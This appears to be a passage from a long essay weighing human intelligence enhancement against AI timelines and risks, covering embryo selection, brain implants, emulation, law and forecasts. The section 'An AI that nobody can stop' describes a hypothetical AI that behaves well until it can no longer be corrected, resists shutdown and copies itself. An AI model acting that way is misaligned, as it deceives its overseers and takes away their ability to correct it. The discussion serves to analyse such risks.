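Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ of about 205, seven standard deviations above the mean, but by his own calculation an average child would gain only 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He assumes that repeated selection could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations, and that a third of this would carry over to IQ, because a score that explains one ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of one third with it. With Herasight's estimate of 0.45 for the correlation, the gain would be about 67 points, still well short of the 105 needed.

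The target makes more sense for a large group, because environment and the genes the score misses would still make the children differ. If a million children had an average IQ of 150 and a standard deviation of about 14, about 50 of them would score above 205. Very clever parents would increase that number.

But these estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each extra standard deviation of score adds as many points as the last. If each one instead adds 10% less than the one before, the average gain falls from 50 points to about 33, and the share of children above 205 falls from about one in 20,000 to fewer than one in five million.

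The linear extrapolation may not hold at extreme polygenic scores. Among UK Biobank's roughly half a million participants, we would expect only one to have a score more than 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. Ten standard deviations is more than twice as far out, and nobody has ever had such a score. Variants that each help a little in an ordinary genome might not help when a person has nearly all of them.

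The scores may also include effects that don't come from the child's own genes. Gusev cites a study in which genetic variants' direct effects on people's cognitive ability correlated at about −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. He concludes only that researchers don't yet understand what these scores measure, not that the genes truly work in opposite directions. An error like that might reduce the gain from one round of embryo selection by a fraction of a point, but repeated selection would multiply the loss.

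An IQ of 205 is also hard to define. Test-makers define a score by the share of people who reach it, and most tests stop at around 160. Higher numbers come from extending a curve, so nobody could confirm that a person had an IQ of 205 rather than 185.

The best evidence on the other side comes from farm animals. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of three commercial breeds from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the oldest breed weighed about 0.9 kg and the newest about 4.2 kg. Decades of selection had taken the birds far outside their original weight range, and the gains had not run out. But breeders could weigh every generation and discard the failures, so they never had to predict 50 years of progress. Someone who carried out ten generations of human selection in a dish would see the results only when the children grew up.

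### Changing an adult brain

Making adults much smarter would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults could consent. The overview's first option is to edit the helpful variants into an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen estimates an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The edits wouldn't produce the full genetic effect, because many genes act while the brain is developing and some cells wouldn't receive the edits.

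The main obstacle is delivering gene edits to the brain. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby boy with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for him alone, to correct one faulty gene in his liver. The liver takes up such treatments easily, but a barrier keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Enhancement would also require hundreds of edits in billions of a healthy person's brain cells, while keeping those cells working.

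People already use brain implants to control computers, but that doesn't show that implants for enhancement are close, because controlling a cursor by thought doesn't make anyone better at thinking. Benson-Tilsen points out that programmers don't know how to write code that would improve how a brain works on a philosophical problem. He is more interested in using implants to link parts of one brain that have few natural connections, or to link two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use the link.

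Benson-Tilsen guesses that a brain implant would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. The device that Neuralink first put into a patient in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes. According to the overview, current electrodes kill more neurons as they go in than they record from. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, so it may become feasible first, but he isn't sure it would make anyone much better at philosophy. He gives no strong reason to expect any particular gain from implants, and there is no evidence from which to calculate one.

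The overview also considers transplanting at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, and using signalling molecules to restore a child's ability to learn in adult brains. The transplant would require risky surgery and better neurons than anyone can grow. Benson-Tilsen says he hasn't looked into the signalling molecules enough to know whether the idea makes sense. He dismisses a long list of milder options, including stimulant drugs, brain training and better sleep, because they don't produce geniuses.

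### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation has the most potential for enhancement, because the size of a skull wouldn't limit an emulated brain. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out how its neurons behave and simulate them. They could then run the copy faster, make more copies, and test changes on one of them while keeping the original safe.

In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, another project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also isn't enough. Benson-Tilsen says researchers understand something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but very little about the slower changes, lasting more than about five seconds, that thinking and learning also require.

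He considers emulation riskier than his other methods for a related reason. A genetically enhanced brain grows by itself, so nobody has to understand how it works. An emulation's builders have to fill every gap in their knowledge with something that seems to work, and the result might think well but have distorted values. A partial success might also teach AI developers how to build a powerful machine that isn't a person. Dai included uploading among his alternatives to writing an AI from scratch, but an upload made this way could be as hard to trust as an AI.

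### What the law allows

The law treats choosing an embryo very differently from editing one. In the United States, no federal law prevents parents from choosing embryos by predicted IQ. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company sells it, and little forces companies to reveal which studies they rely on (Live Science, 2026). Progress Educational Trust reported in 2019 that British law allowed screening only to prevent serious inherited diseases.

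Heritable editing means changing an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting person could pass on to their children. More than 70 countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. No worldwide treaty bans it, but a European convention does in the countries that have ratified the convention. In the United States, Congress has used its annual budgets since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. China tightened its rules after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

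Repeated selection might avoid the bans on editing, because it can work without changing any DNA. But it needs laboratory-made eggs and sperm, and British law, for example, allows fertility clinics to use only those from a person's ovaries or testes. Gene editing in adults faces fewer legal obstacles because regulators treat it as a medical therapy, but they would probably be reluctant to approve risky experiments on healthy people.

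Laws can change, and some countries have none on the subject. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 45% of the public would support genetic choices that prevent disease and about 30% would support those that increase intelligence. He expects acceptance to grow as the methods prove safe, since millions of people have already been born through IVF. One of his critics thinks he underestimates the resistance and points out that many places still ban or reject genetically modified crops despite evidence that they are safe.

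### Comparing the calendars

Suppose funders and regulators cooperate, and strong methods of selecting or editing embryos are ready in 5 to 10 years. That is optimistic, given how much work remains. The first children would be born about a year later. A commenter on *New cause area* thinks an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen says 15 to 20, because John von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. On these estimates, the first enhanced children would become active researchers between 2047 and 2062.

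There is just as much disagreement about when AI will overtake people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030, or soon after 2040 if a treaty delays it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

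| Event | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence in AI Futures Project's scenario, without a treaty | 2030 |
| Superintelligence in the same scenario, with a treaty | Soon after 2040 |
| Children from embryos chosen in 2026 are 15 to 25 years old | 2042–2052 |
| AGI, according to the median superforecaster | 2047 |
| AGI, according to the median expert | 2050 |
| Children born through strong methods are 15 to 25 years old | 2047–2062 |

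The survey's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. But the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Enhancement will arrive in time if the slower forecasts are right and everything goes well in the laboratory. If AI Futures Project is right, the enhanced researchers will still be in primary school or not yet born when superintelligence arrives.

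The delays that AI companies discuss wouldn't make much difference to this plan. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The extra year or two he asked for is less than a tenth of the time that even the fastest version of the plan takes, though it might still be valuable to people working on alignment now.

### Why start if it will probably be too late?

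Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks people shouldn't be very confident that it will. In his example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The chance that it hasn't arrived is about 13% after 40 years (0.95^40) and about 8% after 50. If extra funding allowed enhanced people to make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, it would reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points. If the annual chance is 10%, which makes AGI more likely than not within seven years, the reduction is still about one percentage point.

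This is a good reply to someone who is unsure about AI, but it depends on a substantial chance of a very long wait. At 20% a year, the benefit falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that AGI would certainly be a disaster and that enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If they had a one in five chance of success, the benefit would be a fifth as large in every case.

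Earlier enhancement is more valuable if governments stop or slow AI. If a treaty reduced the annual chance of AGI to 1%, there would be a 67% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI and a 61% chance of reaching year 50. Achieving enhancement in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore raise the chance that it arrives before AGI by about 6 points. Benson-Tilsen regards a pause as the top priority, but he asks what people would do with one. He thinks bringing enhancement forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

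Several readers have suggested enhancing adults instead, since that avoids waiting 15 to 25 years for a child to grow up. An adult researcher would also already know the subject. Someone with an IQ of 145 who gained two standard deviations would have an IQ of 175, and could return to the same problem the following month.

Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he doubts that adult methods would be ready sooner. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people, each with a different genome, but nobody has similar data on brain implants or injections. Researchers would have to treat a volunteer, wait months or years for new ways of thinking to develop, and then test whether the person had become smarter or only better at the tests. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether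 it helps with philosophy. A long series of such experiments could easily take decades.

Genetic methods also have a market, because parents already pay to avoid diseases in their children. The same technology works for intelligence, so companies will develop much of it without help from people who worry about AI. Adult enhancement has no comparable market yet. Philanthropists fund some work on both, and *SFF's HSEE grant round* invites proposals on subjects from chromosome engineering to the brain.

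AI could change this comparison. If it speeds up biology, it could shorten the years of laboratory work that both approaches need, and perhaps solve the problem of delivering edits to the brain, but it can't do much to shorten a childhood. The more useful AI becomes to biologists before anyone builds a superintelligence, the stronger the case for adult methods, even though they look less promising today.

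## What could go wrong on each path

Enhancing people and building AI could both end badly, but some failures would be far worse than others. An unexpected illness in a child born from a selected embryo would be a tragedy for one family, while a superintelligence acting on a wrong theory of consciousness could harm most of the minds that ever exist. We can compare such dangers by asking how each harm would arise, whether anyone would notice in time, whether people could undo it, and how much of what humans value would survive.

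Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists many reasons to think smarter people could make it more likely that AI kills everyone. He thinks some of these reasons are untrue or misleading as he presents them, but others give him pause. He assumes that anybody could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

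### Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner

Benson-Tilsen roughly divides AI research into "Red", which greatly scales up ideas that already work, and "Blue", which looks for new ones. At any given time, Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, but Blue research does more to bring powerful AI closer in the long run. Enhancement would directly help Blue research most, because Blue research depends most on very difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because a few people with ordinary computers and a new theory are harder for inspectors to find than an enormous data centre.

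Red research could gain indirectly, since it has the money and status to recruit enhanced people. Its leaders might also hurry for fear that enhanced people would overtake them or shut them down. Governments might hurry too if a rival country were enhancing its citizens and refusing to share the method.

Regulation would probably gain much less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to enough people takes a lot of work. Those people then need time to think about it, and governments need time to negotiate. Most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults.

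Suppose that when enhancement begins to have an effect, dangerous AI is 40 years away, a method of making AI safe is 60 years away and a worldwide ban is 30 years away. Without enhancement, the ban would come before dangerous AI, but the safety method would not. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research but makes the ban arrive only a fifth sooner, dangerous AI would come first, in 20 years, followed by the ban in 24 and the safety method in 30.

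Safety research may not even double in speed. Benson-Tilsen thinks that it offers fewer useful experiments than ordinary AI research and that its ideas are harder to combine. Researchers must also understand many known obstacles before they can tell where to look, so the work is harder to divide among many people. He concludes that a large number of somewhat smarter people would help AI development more than AI safety, which mainly needs a few extremely smart people. This is another reason to worry about giving everybody small enhancements.

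Muehlhauser has a broader worry about growth, that if enhancement made the whole economy more productive, it could bring dangerous AI closer even if no enhanced person worked on AI. Whether this is bad overall depends on what else could go wrong while people wait. A "state risk" lasts as long as people stay in a situation, such as the risk of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. A "step risk" comes from a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and reaching the transition sooner doesn't remove it.

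If state risks have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and faster growth brings superintelligence in 20 years instead of 40, that growth avoids about 2 percentage points of state risk. But if each lost year of preparation makes an AI disaster a quarter of a point more likely, the 20 lost years add 5 points of AI risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of his book, Bostrom thinks state risks are low compared with the step risk from AI, in which case growth is likely to do more harm than good.

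The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but see no sign that any civilisation has spread among them. Something must usually prevent this, and it probably isn't runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be just as visible. If the obstacle is a disaster that usually comes before AI, waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thinks. But the obstacle could also be something humanity has already got past, such as the origin of life.

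My numbers also assume that enhanced people prepare no better than anyone else. If they got twice as much done each year, 20 years of their preparation would be worth 40 years of ours, and the faster growth wouldn't reduce the total preparation. Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* discusses a similar disagreement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's main arguments, gives one reason on each side. Enhancement is a route to superintelligence, which is a reason to delay it, but it could also help people learn to control a superintelligence, which is a reason to hurry. Bostrom's general principle is to delay technologies that increase existential risk and accelerate those that reduce it, but this doesn't settle the matter because enhancement might do both.

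Bostrom has nonetheless favoured enhancement. *The case for radically enhancing humanity* quotes him as seeing a strong initial case for pursuing it "as vigorously as possible". In an interview quoted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, he also said that people shouldn't judge enhancement only by how it might affect AI.

If enhancement did bring dangerous AI sooner, people might not notice until it was too late. They would see more discoveries and wealth, and most would be pleased. The final disaster would be as hard to undo and as destructive of human values as it would have been without enhancement.

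### People who are harder to restrain

Society has a lot of practice dealing with people of ordinary ability. Benson-Tilsen worries that it would be worse at teaching values to people far outside that range, noticing when they were lying or mistaken, and punishing them when they did wrong. Enhanced people might also decide that society was so badly run that they urgently had to change it, even if that meant breaking the rules.

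This control could fail quite suddenly. He compares it to tax evasion. To extend the comparison, suppose a tax office can investigate 1,000 cases a year. If 900 people cheat, it can investigate all of them, and most people will decide that cheating isn't worth it. If 10,000 people cheat, nine out of ten escape, which encourages others to try.

If cautious parents and governments hold back from enhancement, the early users will tend to be overconfident or willing to ignore rules, and their children may learn the same attitudes. A government that forces parents to have enhanced children could later force those children to work on AI. In countries hostile to enhancement, persecution could make enhanced people bitter or reckless.

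Enhancement could change other people's values too. Those who hadn't benefited might feel they no longer had any say in the future and stop trying to influence it. Countries quarrelling over enhancement might be unable to agree on an AI treaty. These problems would at least be visible, and people have recovered from bitter political conflicts before. But they might not recover in time if they were also trying to stop an AI race.

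An early group of enhanced people could become powerful without intending to. If they formed a close community and mostly agreed with one another, outsiders might assume they were right and let them build an AI that nobody else would have been allowed to build. Their ability could also grow faster than their judgement. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. It is uncertain how closely wisdom follows IQ, but people are likely to raise IQ first because tests for it already exist.

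A single person might also seize power. In a review of Bostrom's book, Gillis describes how somebody who made themselves smarter would be better able to invent the next improvement, and could leave everyone else behind if they acted selfishly. This is a serious danger with brain implants or uploads, which a person might upgrade repeatedly, but it is much less likely with embryo selection. *Superintelligence 6* points out that the time children take to grow up limits how fast genetic enhancement can go. People would have about 20 years to notice a future tyrant's character, and many others born at the same time would be just as clever.

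But a dictator of ordinary intelligence could employ enhanced scientists to build better weapons and surveillance. The dictator would still eventually die, and would still depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Tyranny could become permanent if the scientists found a cure for ageing or built obedient machines to replace the soldiers.

### Ability without goodness

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that enhancing people's intelligence is dangerous unless their morals improve too. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their fear that "a single satanic character could eradicate all life on Earth". Persson and Savulescu thought this might soon be possible even if people became more capable only through traditional means such as education.

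In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), a reply to their paper, the philosopher John Harris quotes their argument as five claims. In short:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups can harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
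4. Nobody can improve humanity's morals that much at present, and this is unlikely to change soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until effective moral enhancement exists.

They used "moral enhancement" mostly to mean drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought it should be compulsory if safe and effective.

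A few bad people can matter a lot. Suppose one person in 100 million would destroy the world if they could, which is 80 people out of 8 billion. If only one person in a million is able to do it, and ability is unrelated to malice, the chance that at least one of the 80 is able is about one in 12,500. If enhancement raises the share of able people to one in a thousand, the chance rises to about 8%. Moral enhancement would have to reform 99.9% of the people who want to destroy the world to cancel out this increase. These figures are invented, but they show why making most people a little kinder wouldn't be enough.

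Harris thinks the first claim is obviously false. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, tackled a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all in moments. Vaccination has also saved enormous numbers of people from smallpox.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are possible but opportunities for them are rare. Most drivers could kill several people any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save that many at once. Eradicating smallpox took about ten years and had to cover every country, while someone who released a modified virus at the major airports could cause a global epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which can fall if one card is removed and stands only while all or most of the cards stay in place.

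I think Persson and Savulescu are right about this. Rescuers would have to stop every attack, because an attacker only has to succeed once to destroy the world.

Harris has better objections to relying on moral enhancement. People can cause a catastrophe through carelessness or incompetence, and better morals may not prevent that. Cleverer scientists could also protect people from diseases and asteroids, so delaying cognitive enhancement would cause deaths every day. The first objection is especially relevant to AI, because the disasters Dai feared were accidents caused by people trying to build a safe superintelligence.

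Harris also worries about freedom, since he sees no virtue in doing good if you can't do otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons that good people do now. We don't usually think someone is less free because they couldn't bring themselves to commit murder.

The two sides are closer on policy than they first appear. Persson and Savulescu say they never recommended putting all cognitive enhancement on hold, and they want some of the science it accelerates to be used for moral enhancement. Fenton had already pointed out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that faster science might make dramatic moral enhancement possible.

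In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers who work on moral enhancement, under careful regulation. Once those researchers had developed safe moral enhancement, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, but only if they accepted both.

That could work for a drug, which a researcher can start and stop taking. It wouldn't work for embryo selection, because nobody knows which embryo will grow up to study moral enhancement, and a child can't accept a condition before birth. Moral enhancement also requires somebody to decide what counts as better morals. Most people would agree about reducing cruelty, but a government might also want to make children more loyal, or more willing to sacrifice a few people for the many. It could then build a wrong answer to a moral question into the people who were supposed to examine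 that question.

### Children created for a purpose

Failed genetic enhancement would most directly harm the children born from edited embryos. It could also harm their descendants, who can inherit the edits (McConnell and Blasimme, 2019). Daley (2019) reports that almost all of the more than 60 groups that had examined genome editing considered its clinical use in embryos premature, even though unintended edits had become very rare with the best techniques. Some of the groups thought it might eventually be acceptable for preventing inherited disease, which is easier to justify than trying to make a healthy child smarter.

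Some harms could take decades to appear. A programme might produce 10,000 enhanced children a year, with a side effect that raises their risk of a serious illness at age 40 from 1% to 2%. By the time the first children turned 40, there would be about 400,000 of them, and roughly 4,000 would become ill because of the side effect. People could then stop the programme, and the enhanced adults could screen their embryos for the harmful change. This would protect future generations but wouldn't cure the people who already had it. That would be terrible, but humanity and its values would survive.

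Nobody consents to their own genes, but children enhanced to help save the world would also grow up knowing what others expected them to do with their lives. In a comment on Muehlhauser's 2013 discussion of enhancement, one reader suggested that his institute could pay for its employees to have enhanced children, who might grow up to care about AI safety. One of these children might want to be a musician instead. If two thirds of them chose other careers, the sponsors would need three times as many children to get the same number of researchers, so they would be tempted to pressure the children into research.

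Such pressure would also make the children less useful as philosophers. Enhancement is meant to produce people who can notice when everyone else is wrong. If their parents and teachers raise them to believe one theory about AI, their agreement with it tells us little. The sponsors would have to be willing to create people who might conclude that the project was a mistake.

Enhancing adult volunteers avoids the problem of consent but not the medical danger. A surgeon can turn off a brain implant but can't necessarily reverse the damage from putting it in.

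Unequal access is another danger. *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on genetic technology, warns of new forms of inequality, discrimination and conflict. If only rich families could afford large enhancements, they might gain most of the best jobs and political offices and then pass the advantage on. Other parents would have good reason to feel, even before their children were born, that those children couldn't compete.

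Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a strong moral reason to give everyone access once the expensive early work is finished. But wide access lets more people build something dangerous, while narrow access concentrates power. People would have to decide which danger they were better prepared for. Wide access at least leaves more people able to resist a group that abuses its power.

### Uploads that stop being human

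A whole brain emulation starts as a copy of a person. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom doubts three possible reasons to think emulations would be safer than other AI: people understand human behaviour better, an emulation would inherit human values, and emulations might lead to a slower intelligence explosion. For example, a copy might be accurate enough to do useful work but not accurate enough to preserve the person's values. Even an accurate copy could be dangerous, because humans are often not very nice.

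The greater risk may come from changing a successful copy. Suppose a company repeatedly makes many versions of an emulated worker with slightly different brains and keeps whichever works hardest. If each round makes the worker care 1% less about friendship, nobody is likely to notice the change from one round to the next. After 100 rounds, the worker cares 37% as much as the original person did, and after 500 rounds less than 1% as much, though it might still remember its childhood and talk like a human.

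This could happen quickly if the emulations ran much faster than ordinary brains. Sandberg (2018) warns that people can lose control of sped-up processes because they can't keep track of the changes, and that competition can make this less safe. A company that stopped to check each new version for lost values would fall behind one that didn't.

One advantage of emulation is that a company could keep the original copy and go back to it if something went wrong, which nobody can do with a person. But someone would have to want to go back, and if altered emulations were already running the company, they might regard the original as an inefficient worker with strange attachments.

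Even successful emulations might eventually build a different kind of AI, adding a second risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that building AI directly has a 20% chance of disaster. If developing emulations has a 10% chance and their later attempt to build AI has a 12% chance, the total is about 21% (1 − 0.90 × 0.88). The emulations' greater ability would make building AI safer, but the whole path would be no safer than building it directly. Bostrom thinks emulations would probably reduce the risk from the first transition to AI, but is unsure whether they would reduce the total risk. Genetic enhancement has the same problem if its purpose is to produce people who can build a superintelligence.

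### An AI that nobody can stop

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs his argument for how people could lose control of an AI. Intelligence doesn't give a machine good goals. Whatever its goals are, it can usually achieve them better with more resources, and a superintelligence would be able to take those resources, including the ones people need to live. An AI whose only goal was to settle a question in population ethics might therefore turn every city into computers to think about the question for longer.

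People might not notice the danger beforehand. An AI that expected its developers to correct its goals would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer correct them. *Why would making humans smarter help?* adds that developers have no known correct answers to train an AI on specifically for alignment research, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. So they could follow the AI's advice carefully and still build something that would kill them.

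If people lost control of a superintelligence, they probably couldn't undo the mistake. It could copy itself and would have good reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Some human ideas might survive in its records, but it wouldn't necessarily care about them.

An AI that obeyed its owners would avoid this disaster but could help them seize power, a risk that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns about. A dictator wouldn't have to work to keep millions of obedient AIs loyal, as they would with enhanced human followers, who can change their minds. The tyranny could therefore last much longer. It would reflect human values, but perhaps only those of one person.

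### Getting the philosophy wrong everywhere at once

AI could also fail while trying to do what people want. Imagine that a widely trusted AI concludes that a certain kind of digital mind can't suffer, so companies create a trillion of these minds and make them work constantly. If the AI is wrong, it has helped cause more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Or the AI might conclude that some very simple program is happy when it actually feels nothing, and people might then fill other planets with computers running it.

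Human philosophers can make the same mistakes, but they rarely all make them together. If a million copies of one AI advise every government, they may all be wrong for the same reason. If that AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about consciousness, there is a 20% chance that the whole world gets it wrong. If ten independent societies each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be only about one in 10 million.

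On average, a fifth of the world would follow the wrong theory in either case, so having many societies doesn't reduce the expected number of victims. But it makes it much more likely that at least one society has the right theory and can try to persuade the others. This advantage disappears if the societies all buy their advice from the same AI company, or if each makes its choice permanent.

People might not notice the mistake, because the world might be peaceful and rich, and its digital minds might say they were happy. If the AI still accepted correction, people could change its theory once they discovered the problem. But they would first need a reason to doubt advice that had been excellent on every question they could check, and the change would come too late for the minds that had already suffered.

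Enhanced philosophers would make this kind of failure less likely if they reasoned better and kept disagreeing in public. But those who favour enhancement first still expect the enhanced philosophers to build a superintelligence eventually. If these philosophers built a mistaken theory into it, the result could be just as bad and as permanent.

### Would a failed enhancement project leave a better future?

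In 2011, Dai suggested that the future would be more likely to reflect at least some human values after a disastrous enhancement project than after a disastrous AI project. The table compares the worst plausible form of each failure.

| Failure | Would anyone notice in time? | Could people undo it? | What would be left of human values? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhanced children have a hidden illness | Perhaps only after decades | Partly | Nearly everything |
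| Enhanced people start a lasting tyranny | Probably | Perhaps, unless the rulers stop ageing or replace their followers | The rulers' values |
| Enhanced people build a dangerous AI | Perhaps not | Probably not | Perhaps nothing |
| Companies alter emulated minds too far | Perhaps not | Only if somebody keeps and restores the originals | Possibly very little |
| People lose control of an AI | Perhaps not | Probably not | Perhaps nothing |
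| An AI spreads a wrong philosophical theory | Perhaps never | Only while it accepts correction | A great deal, with one terrible mistake |

Dai's claim is right about the first two failures. A society of enhanced people would probably still have families, friendships and arguments, even if it were badly governed. The claim is wrong about the third, because having cleverer builders would not give the AI more reason to care about human values. It may also be wrong about emulations that have changed too much, although Dai included uploading among his alternatives to AI.

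He was comparing enhancement with an AI that programmers wrote from scratch. Today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so one that escaped control might keep some human values too. But it could also understand those values without sharing them. The difference between the two paths remains, but it is less certain than it looked in 2011.

It also isn't always better for human values to survive, because cruelty and revenge are human too. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a very good future is worth 100, and a failed AI project always leads to extinction. A failed enhancement project has a 50% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of a disappointing society worth 30, and a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny worth −50. Its expected value is 7 (0.4 × 30 − 0.1 × 50), which is better than extinction. If the tyranny is worth −200 instead, the expected value falls to −8, which is worse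 than extinction. In both cases, human values are more likely to survive if enhancement fails than if AI does.

Dai's claim is therefore most reassuring when genetic enhancement is slow and an effective ban on advanced AI is in place. People would have decades to notice tyrants and medical problems, and the enhanced researchers couldn't start building a superintelligence as soon as they thought they knew how. Without the ban, the most likely disaster from enhancement may be the AI catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.
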